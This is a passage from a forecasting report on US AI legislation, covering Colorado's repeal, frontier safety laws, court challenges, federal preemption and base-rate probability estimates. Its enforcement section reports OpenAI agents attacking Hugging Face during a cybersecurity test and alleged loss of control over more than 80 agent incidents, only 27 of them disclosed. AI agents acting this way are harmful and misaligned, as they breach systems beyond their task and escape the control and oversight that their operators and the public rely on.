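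The draft applied only when a tool "materially influences" a decision, which CAID considers a narrower test than the original. The final law uses the same phrase, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Legislators also added a rule that voids contract clauses protecting a company from the cost of its own discriminatory use of these tools. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised clients to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

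Colorado was already replacing the act before Trump's order and xAI's lawsuit, which suggests that federal pressure didn't start the repeal. The work group began two months before the order and published its draft three weeks before xAI sued. Its members, who included consumer groups, hospitals and large technology companies, backed the draft unanimously. Holland & Knight attributed the repeal to months of legal and political pressure, and the lawsuit did come just before the final vote. But the lawsuit may have mattered more as a backup in case legislators didn't finish in time. The law firm Proskauer saw it as a sign of growing concern that they might not.

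The legislature had already tried to amend the act and then postponed it once. As with the EU's high-risk duties, a first postponement is a good reason to lower the estimated probability that a duty will start on its new date.

### When the frontier laws start

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three frontier laws that passes the checklist today. Private parties can't sue over most of it, but an employee who wins a case under its whistleblower provisions can recover legal fees, according to *SB 53*.

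Illinois's act formally starts on the same day as New York's, but in two stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* separates them:

| Illinois duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Filing a disclosure statement with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protections, including an anonymous reporting channel | 1 January 2027 |
| Publishing a safety framework | 1 January 2028 |
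| Yearly independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |

The audit requirement that sets Illinois's law apart won't bind anyone for another year. Even though that law has passed, a US developer is unlikely to face an enforceable state audit requirement by the end of 2027 unless Massachusetts enacts its proposal and brings it into force quickly.

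More models will probably fall under these laws by the time all the laws apply. Analysts expect about 30 models above 10^26 computing operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The main duties would still cover far fewer companies than models, because one developer can have many models and smaller developers are exempt.

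Each law also lets developers comply by following a substantially equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. Illinois accepts such a standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as those in the Illinois law. A federal standard could therefore replace much of what the state laws require without Congress overriding them.

### Enforcement so far

No authority is known to have brought a case under any of the three frontier laws. This is weak evidence about how often states will enforce them, because two haven't taken effect and SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by early December. However, California has already had two occasions to enforce SB 53.

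In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed the claim (Fortune, 2026), and no official case is known to have followed.

The second, and much bigger, was the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under SB 53, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the law covers a limited set of incidents outside an evaluation, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack were taking a cybersecurity test at the time.

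SB 53 meets every item on the checklist but did not apply to the case most people would have expected it to cover. Forecasters therefore need to check a law's definitions as well as its start date. Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to that case. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

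California acted anyway, using older laws that were not written for AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. He says the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

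The penalties are much smaller per violation than under SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than the fines.

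Other plaintiffs have used the same approach. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI under laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices, as Zweifel-Keegan describes. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups could not have sued directly under SB 53.

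That makes at least nine state lawsuits against a frontier developer in the autumn of 2026, none of them under a frontier AI safety law. The question "Will a state sue a frontier developer over safety?" had already resolved yes, but it is very different from "Will a state sue under a frontier AI safety law?"

### AI laws in court

Courts have blocked few AI laws so far. The main known challenges are these:

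| Law | What it does | Challenger | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Restricts deceptive election deepfakes | A video creator and others | Blocked in 2024, struck down in 2025 |
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove or label election deepfakes | The same group and X | Struck down in 2025 |
| California AB 2013 | Makes developers summarise their training data | xAI | No order against it known |
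| Colorado SB 24-205 | Would have made companies prevent algorithmic discrimination | xAI and the Justice Department | Enforcement halted, then the law was replaced |
| Minnesota's nudification ban | Bans AI tools that make nude images of people | xAI, with Justice Department support | Pending in August 2026 |

A federal judge struck down the two election laws, finding that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

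xAI argues that having to publish the summaries AB 2013 requires would force it to speak and would take its trade secrets without compensation. The law is modest, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks the case is worth following because the same arguments could be used against other transparency laws. The frontier laws also require companies to publish information, but they let developers leave out sensitive details. That may weaken the trade secret argument, but it does little to answer the forced speech argument.

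In Colorado, the Justice Department relied on another part of the Constitution, the guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the act violated this guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while permitting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument has little bearing on a law about catastrophic risk.

Accounts of the Colorado order differ. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls it a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement during the case. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on an injunction request that xAI would file only after the state finished its rules. Both could be true if the judge signed an order that the parties had agreed on. In that case, the judge would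 not have decided whether the act was constitutional, so counting the act as a law that lost in court would be a mistake.

About 1.4% of the AI laws passed since the start of 2024 have faced one of these five challenges, and enforcement stopped at least briefly for three laws, or 0.8%. The total of 367 laws combines MultiState's count of 99 for 2024 with NYU's counts of 159 for 2025 and 109 for the first half of 2026. These estimates are minimums, since the list of cases is surely incomplete.

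An estimate of 1% is much too low for the chance that a court order delays a law imposing broad duties on AI companies. Of the seven laws in the checklist table, xAI has challenged at least two, and a court order halted one. One out of seven gives a Laplace estimate of 22%, with an interval from 3% to 53%. A starting estimate of 10% to 20% seems reasonable, with a lower figure for narrow laws and a higher one for laws that restrict speech.

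xAI brought three of the five challenges, so they aren't independent. OpenAI and Anthropic posted the summaries that AB 2013 requires and didn't sue. Whether one particular company objects to a law may therefore predict a lawsuit better than anything in the law's text.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 to try to stop state AI laws without waiting for Congress, which has repeatedly failed to pass preemption. The order assigns tasks to several federal bodies, but it can't repeal a state law.

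| Part of the order | Task | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Challenge state laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" | Set up in January 2026; the Justice Department joined the Colorado case in April and backed xAI in Minnesota in August |
| Commerce Department list | Identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 | Publication not confirmed |
| Funding threat | Restrict broadband and other grants to states with such laws | No sign of money withheld by June |
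| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal reporting standard that would override state laws | No action by July |

The Colorado filing seems to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer. AI Law Wiki's *XAI Corp v Weiser* attributes the filing to the task force. This is likely but unconfirmed. The Justice Department didn't answer when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado's was the only state law that the order criticised by name, so the filing is weak evidence of which law might be next.

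ABC News reported in mid-June that the White House had given no indication that it had gone to court against a state's AI law. On a plain reading, the Justice Department's April filing in Colorado contradicts that, though by June Colorado had replaced the law, and the department had joined an existing lawsuit rather than starting one. The department also got involved in an existing lawsuit in Minnesota, where it filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

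The Minnesota filing also suggests that the order's exemptions offer limited protection. The White House had promised not to target state laws that protect consumers and children, and a ban on nudification tools seems close to that category.

The department is not known to have challenged the frontier laws, and a challenge would need a different argument from the one it used in Colorado. Crowell & Moring also find it unclear whether a standard from the communications commission could override state laws and survive in court, since Congress hasn't clearly given the commission that power.

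Federal pressure on a state AI law can continue after the law is repealed. In July 2026, a new federal proposal against state AI laws still cited Colorado's act, two months after the act was repealed (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In November, the Justice Department created a second AI task force, but it coordinates criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI (Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*), so its cases shouldn't be counted as challenges to state laws.

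States can also preempt local laws. California and Illinois bar their cities from regulating frontier AI, so a frontier safety ordinance in San Francisco or Chicago has almost no chance of being enforceable. New York's law does not address local regulation.

### Whether companies comply before anyone enforces

Some evidence suggests that a law can have an effect even if nobody has enforced it. Most of this evidence is about documents that companies publish.

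AB 2013 is the clearest example of companies complying with an AI law before it has been enforced against anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries after their duty to do so had started, but before California had taken any enforcement action under the law.

On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a frontier safety governance framework designed to match the California, New York and Illinois requirements. Illinois would not require one for another 19 months. But OpenAI had endorsed the bill, and leading developers were already publishing safety policies, so it might have released a similar framework without the law.

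The evidence from Colorado is weaker. After the repeal, Proskauer advised employers who had been preparing for the June date to redirect their work to the new law. This implies that some had started preparing, but doesn't show how many or how far they had got.

There is less reason to be confident that companies comply when outsiders can't see their conduct. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs California's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If Bonta proves the gap between 80 incidents and 27 disclosures, it would show how much a company can leave out when it decides what to publish.

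This is moderate evidence that the largest developers will publish a required document before anyone forces them to. It is weak evidence about smaller companies, and there is almost no evidence that an unenforced law changes how a developer tests or releases a model. Forecasters can therefore allow for early compliance when predicting whether developers will publish frameworks, but they should wait for an audit, an investigation or a court order before predicting safer testing.

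## Combining the rates into a forecast and checking it

Michigan's frontier bill will probably expire with the legislature's term, and its supporters can reintroduce it in January 2027. If they do, and the new bill requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework or pay a civil penalty, the chance that Michigan can enforce that requirement by the end of 2028 is about 2%.

### A frontier bill in Michigan

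The estimate uses the three-factor product, but splits the last factor, enforceability, into four parts.

| Step | Estimate | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan enacts the bill | 8% | 4% to 16% | 4.4% of the state's 2025 bills, adjusted |
| The framework duty survives | 80% | 40% to 99% | 3 of 3 frontier laws |
| The start date falls by the end of 2028 | 52% | 30% to 75% | Delays written into the three frontier laws |
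| The legislature keeps that date | 67% | 28% to 95% | 3 of 4 broad state laws |
| No court order blocks the law | 85% | 80% to 90% | Lawsuits against broad state laws |
| Congress doesn't override it | 90% | 80% to 97% | Failed preemption attempts since 2025 |
| All six | 1.7% | 0.4% to 4% | |

The 4.4% was counted in August 2026, with months of the term left, so 5% is a fair guess for a full term. Frontier bills have become law somewhat more often than their states' general rates would predict, but perhaps by chance, so the estimate for them is only half again as high, about 8%.

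Estimating whether the law would start in time takes more judgment. California's law took effect 3 months after its signing, New York's takes effect after 12 months, and Illinois's framework duty starts after 18. Michigan's legislature has two years to pass the bill. This estimate assumes that, if the bill passes, there is a 40% chance it passes in the first year. It also assumes that a law passed in the first year has an 80% chance of starting in time, and one passed in the second year has a 33% chance. If the bill passes, the chance that the law starts in time is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.33, or 52%.

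Multiplying all the low ends of the ranges gives 0.1%, and all the high ends 10%. That is too wide, because six estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

combined ratio = exp(√(sum of (ln r)²))

Here r is the ratio between a factor's estimate and one end of its range. The combined ratio is about 4.2 for the low end and 2.4 for the high end, which gives the range of 0.4% to 4% in the table. Most of the upward uncertainty comes from enactment, so news that a committee had scheduled a vote would matter more than any new evidence about courts.

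The choice of state matters just as much. In Colorado, 45% of the main AI bills became law. Bills that bind companies pass a little more than half as often as other AI bills, so halving that rate gives about 22%. Colorado's session ends in spring, so nearly any law passed in 2027 would take effect by the end of 2028. The same bill would have about a 9% chance there, five times the Michigan figure.

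### At least one new state law in 2027

A forecast that some state will pass a frontier law is very different from a forecast about Michigan. In 2025, fewer than a tenth of the bills that proposed duties on AI companies became law, but there were so many of them that 28 did. For *n* independent bills that each have a chance *p* of passing:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten bills each have a 10% chance of becoming law and their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one becomes law is therefore about 65%.

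Those numbers are also reasonable for frontier bills in 2027, if a success means a law that makes the largest developers publish a safety framework. Outside the three states that already have such a law, five proposals have reached an outcome and none succeeded. With 0 successes in 5, Laplace's rule gives an estimated success rate of 14%. Adding ten imaginary cases at the 9% rate for private-sector mandates instead gives 6%. The midpoint of these two estimates is 10%.

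The number of bills is also a guess. Connecticut, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, Michigan, Massachusetts and New Jersey have considered a relevant proposal. Texas and the other states that held no regular session in 2026 will meet again, so ten states seems plausible.

| States with a bill | Chance in each | At least one law |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 15 | 14% | 90% |

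The past pace of frontier laws implies a similar probability. Three states each enacted one from 2024 through 2026, an average of one a year. If new laws arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 2027 is 63%. Using only 2025 and 2026, when all three passed, raises the chance to 78%.

The question also needs a rule on whether to count Massachusetts's current bill, which could pass in the first days of January. The 65% forecast excludes that bill. Including it, with a 20% chance that the governor signs it in 2027, would raise the forecast to 72%.

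### Shared causes and copying

The formula assumes that each bill passes or fails independently of the others, which isn't true. The Senate removed the ten-year ban on state AI rules in one vote, and Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimates that the ban would have stopped more than 1,000 state bills.

Suppose the national climate in 2027 is equally likely to be hostile or friendly to frontier bills, and each of the ten has a 2% chance in the hostile case and 18% in the friendly one. The average is still 10%, and the expected number of laws is still one. But the chance of at least one is lower:

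0.5 × (1 − 0.98^10) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.82^10) = 52%

The bills now tend to pass or fail together, so the chance of three or more laws rises from 7% to 13%. In the extreme case, where all ten pass or all ten fail, the chance of at least one law is only 10%.

A serious incident would make the bills' outcomes more alike, but it would also raise their average chance of passing. If there is a one in four chance of an incident that triples every bill's chance of passing to 30%, and each bill's chance otherwise stays at 10%, the chance that at least one becomes law is 73%.

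Preemption works in the other direction, and it threatens laws already in force as well as bills. Suppose five states have frontier laws, and each law has an independent 20% chance of being unenforceable on a given date. The chance that all five are unenforceable is then only 0.03%. Adding a 10% chance that Congress overrides them all raises it to about 10%. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have created this kind of shared risk.

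New state laws may make preemption more likely. The Carnegie Endowment finds that Congress rarely overrides state laws without replacing them with federal rules, and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. The best time for preemption seems to be after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. New York reduced the conflict by moving its law close to California's, while the tests proposed in Massachusetts would increase it.

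Illinois modelled its law on California's and New York's, and Dougherty describes the signing as part of a push for a national framework built by states. Such copying can raise the expected number of new laws without changing the chance of at least one. If the ten bills come up one after another, and each has a 10% chance until one passes and a 20% chance after that, the chance of at least one law is still 65%, but the expected number rises from 1 to about 1.35.

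The laws already passed could raise the odds for all ten from the start, since a sponsor can now offer a text that large developers have accepted. Those laws also influence what a new law contains. Lobbyists who wanted New York to follow SB 53 argued that uniform state rules would give companies certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

### A federal limit on superintelligence

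For Congress, suppose the question is whether it will enact a law by the end of 2028 that forbids private developers to build or train AI beyond some stated level. A duty to publish plans wouldn't count, and neither would an executive order. Someone will almost certainly introduce such a bill, so the forecast needs two factors:

P(limit enacted) = P(Congress enacts a broad frontier AI law) × P(the law contains a binding limit)

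The privacy bills suggested a 3% to 10% chance per Congress for a broad, bipartisan mandate on technology companies, so the first factor is about 6%. There is hardly any evidence for the second. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have barred the release of some dangerous models, and neither ban became law. Laplace's rule gives 25% for 0 out of 2. A limit on development is stricter than a ban on release, but a federal law might also respond to a greater danger, so 10% to 50% seems a fair range for the second factor.

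Multiplying the rates gives 1.5%, with a range from about 0.5% to 3.5%. The 1.5% figure is close to the highest rate consistent with the Brennan Center's record of 150 failed AI bills.

The change of control in Congress doesn't make a limit much more likely, because the president, whose administration prefers light regulation, stays in office until January 2029. Unless he changes his mind, a limit would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

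### Reasons to depart from past rates

All these rates come from years when AI was less capable than it will be in 2027. They also provide little evidence of how legislators respond to an AI attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after most state legislatures had finished for the year. The sessions that begin in January will be the first regular ones since the attack.

The largest companies have also changed their positions. Anthropic judged SB 1047 good on balance in 2024, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, an appeal to the bill's supporters. Much of the industry fought the bill. By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the Illinois law. Their support removes a large obstacle for similar bills, but it helps stronger bills less, as OpenAI's opposition in Massachusetts shows.

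Public support is weaker evidence. More than 4,000 people called Newsom's office in September 2024 to ask him to sign SB 1047, and over 7,000 signed a petition, but he vetoed it. Calls and petitions measure how well a campaign is organised as much as what voters think. Smith also notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, so a governor who ignores public support for an AI bill may lose few votes.

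Lobbying money works against the bills. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes an effort to discourage AI regulation "at all costs". Lobbying hasn't stopped the main state bills altogether, but SB 53 lost its audit requirement and the RAISE Act lost far more. This suggests that lobbying money should reduce the second factor, the chance that a duty survives, more than the first. It may also have kept some bills from being introduced, an effect that can't be seen in passage rates.

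### What earlier shocks produced

Disasters in other fields have often led to new laws, but not reliably.

| Shock | Federal response |
|---|---|
| Poisonous medicine kills more than 100 Americans, autumn 1937 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 |
| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts, July 2002 |
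| Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill, April 2010 | New agency rules, but no broad law on drilling safety |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Senate blocked wider background checks, April 2013 |

The two oil spills are the most useful comparison because the industry and the kind of harm were similar. After the first, Congress passed a major law within 17 months. After the second, which was much larger, the House passed a drilling bill but the Senate didn't. The government still halted deepwater drilling for several months and wrote stricter safety rules, using powers it already had. The 2026 export controls on Anthropic also relied on existing powers.

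Organised opposition can stop a proposal even after a shock like the Sandy Hook shooting. The background check proposal that followed won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. New York, by contrast, passed a strict gun law within five weeks of the shooting. Congress passed a gun safety law in 2022, after further mass shootings.

Timing also depended on whether a proposal was ready. Congress had been considering a new food and drug law since 1933, and it had debated oil spill liability for years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground. Legislators responding to an AI disaster could start from the FRONTIER Act or the state laws, and would probably do so before writing a limit on superintelligence.

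These five cases can't supply a passage rate, because people remember the shocks that produced famous laws and forget many that produced nothing. The Hugging Face attack also killed nobody, unlike most of the events in the table. More than four months later, it had led to lawsuits but no federal statute.

A moderate adjustment therefore seems best, and it is easier to make in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Raising the odds by half gives 1.5 to 9, or 14%. Applying that increase to the chance of enactment in each forecast changes the results as follows:

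| Forecast | From past rates | With higher odds |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan can enforce a framework duty by the end of 2028 | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| At least one more state enacts a frontier law in 2027 | 52% | 60% |
| Congress enacts a limit on superintelligence by the end of 2028 | 1.5% | 2.2% |

The middle row uses the version in which the national climate is either hostile or friendly. A range of 30% to 85% is reasonable for that row, because both the number of bills and each bill's chances are uncertain.

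The federal forecast should also allow for a disaster much worse than any so far. If there is a 10% chance of one by 2028, and a 20% chance that Congress would respond with a binding limit in time, the estimate rises from 2.2% to about 4%. The 10% and 20% are guesses. If the chance of a disaster were 30%, the estimate would be about 8%.

### Whether rules arrive before the AI they are meant for

The main laws that passed took two to five years to go from first proposal to enforceable duties, including in two states where the duties are scheduled but not yet enforceable.

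| Law | First proposal | Main duties enforceable | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, counted from SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027, if on time | 22 |
| Illinois framework and audit duties | February 2026 | January 2028, if on time | 23 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, counted from the first merged bill | February 2023 | January 2026 | 35 |
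| EU rules on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 |

At the pace of the three states, a proposal introduced in January 2027 would become enforceable around December 2028. This table includes only proposals that succeeded, so most proposals would take longer or fail.

Some forecasters expect AI to change enormously before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

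Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They convert these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends in research skill and automation, mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

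If they are right, no frontier law proposed in 2027 is likely to bind the developer that first builds such a system. Only rules already enacted would be in force, and the Illinois audit wouldn't have started. A government that wanted to stop a release would have to use existing powers.

People who expect slower progress argue that writing code faster removes only one constraint on research, because experiments still need scarce computing power. They add that skill at programming and mathematics may not carry over to jobs with slow feedback or physical work, and that companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. In their view, dramatic results in a few fields are compatible with a much longer wait for AI that can do nearly everything.

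The evidence for the fast forecast does not rule out this view. METR wouldn't be surprised by a speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would mean less than a third of the extra progress in its main estimate. Lifland and colleagues note that self-reported productivity gains may be too high and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member's median date for AI that replaces human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter. At that time, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they later inferred in November. Progress may have been faster than they expected, or one new report may have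 influenced them too much.

Slower progress would make the base rates more useful. If transformative AI is ten years away, legislators have many more sessions to act. At one new state a year, about 13 states would have frontier laws by the end of 2036. A forecaster who is unsure about AI progress can make a separate estimate for each case and weight the estimates by how likely each case is.

### How forecasting platforms did

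Prediction markets and forecasting sites offer a check on estimates made from past rates. Manifold runs markets in which people trade on outcomes, mostly with play money. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus combine people's stated probabilities.

The crowd's best forecast was on SB 1047. Before the veto, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* listed a 26% chance that the bill would become law and a 75% chance of a veto. In an earlier debate, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant asked why the chance should be so far above the governor's usual veto rate of about 15%. Others were right to depart from that rate, pointing to his national ambitions and his relations with technology companies.

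Traders did less well on the RAISE Act. In December 2025, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* gave it a 43% chance of becoming law. The governor signed it about a week later.

The largest miss was in Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025), where the crowd gave a 72.4% chance that a court would block some part of SB 53. No court is known to have done so. The forecast dates from early in the question's life and had risen 13 points in a month, soon after the president's order against state AI laws, so the crowd may have lowered it later.

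The Brier score makes these results comparable. It is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. A 26% forecast for something that doesn't happen scores 0.26², or 0.07, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Outcome | Crowd | Score | Past rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | No | 26% | 0.07 | 85% | 0.72 |
| RAISE Act becomes law | Yes | 43% | 0.32 | 96% | 0.00 |
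| A court blocks part of SB 53 | No, as far as known | 72% | 0.52 | 15% | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.31 | | 0.25 |

The past rates are the 15% veto rate from the 2024 debate, the average governor's veto rate, and the middle of the 10% to 20% estimate for court orders. The court-order estimate has an unfair advantage because it draws on cases decided after the crowd made its forecast.

Averaging the two approaches would have beaten a coin toss on these three questions, though neither did so alone. The averaged forecasts are 56%, 70% and 44%, which score 0.20. The crowd knew about Newsom's politics, and including the base rate limited the effect of alarming news about lawsuits.

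Forecasters were mostly right to expect no federal AI legislation. In December 2025, the consensus on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that a federal statute regulating AI systems or their development would pass by year's end. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) showed a 0.1% chance that a moratorium of at least five years would become law. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) showed 3% for a moratorium of any length. Both moratorium figures may date from after the Senate voted to remove the moratorium, in which case they show little forecasting skill.

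Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* is still unresolved. It stood at 38% with only six traders, and at 24% once there were 13. Both probabilities look high, because no federal framework had left committee by the autumn. But a narrow preemption clause would also count, and someone could attach one to a must-pass bill in December.

Metaculus also forecast a 35% chance that the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. This is consistent with a forecast of 2% to 4% for a limit on superintelligence, because safety checks are a much weaker rule and the Metaculus question counts regulations and executive orders as well as statutes.

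Several of these questions were hard to settle. The creator of the RAISE market had ruled that a weakened bill would count, but that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not. When the governor signed the bill, the creator thought the answer was unclear and had two AI models compare the texts. Both classified the bill as having become law. The earlier price of 43% therefore reflected doubt about both what the governor would do and how the market would resolve if the bill were weakened. The rules also did not account for federal preemption, so the market could not measure enforceability.

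Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* had a similar problem. Its creator had to decide how large a financial penalty on states would amount to a ban. A penalty of $500 million or less per state would not count, while $40 billion might.

There are far too few resolved questions to judge the platforms. About a dozen of their questions concern AI laws with a known or likely outcome, but these cover only about six separate events, because several platforms asked about SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the moratorium. Two of those events were close contests over a bill that had already passed a legislature. It would take roughly 50 independent events to tell whether events that forecasters call 10% likely happen 10% of the time or 20%.
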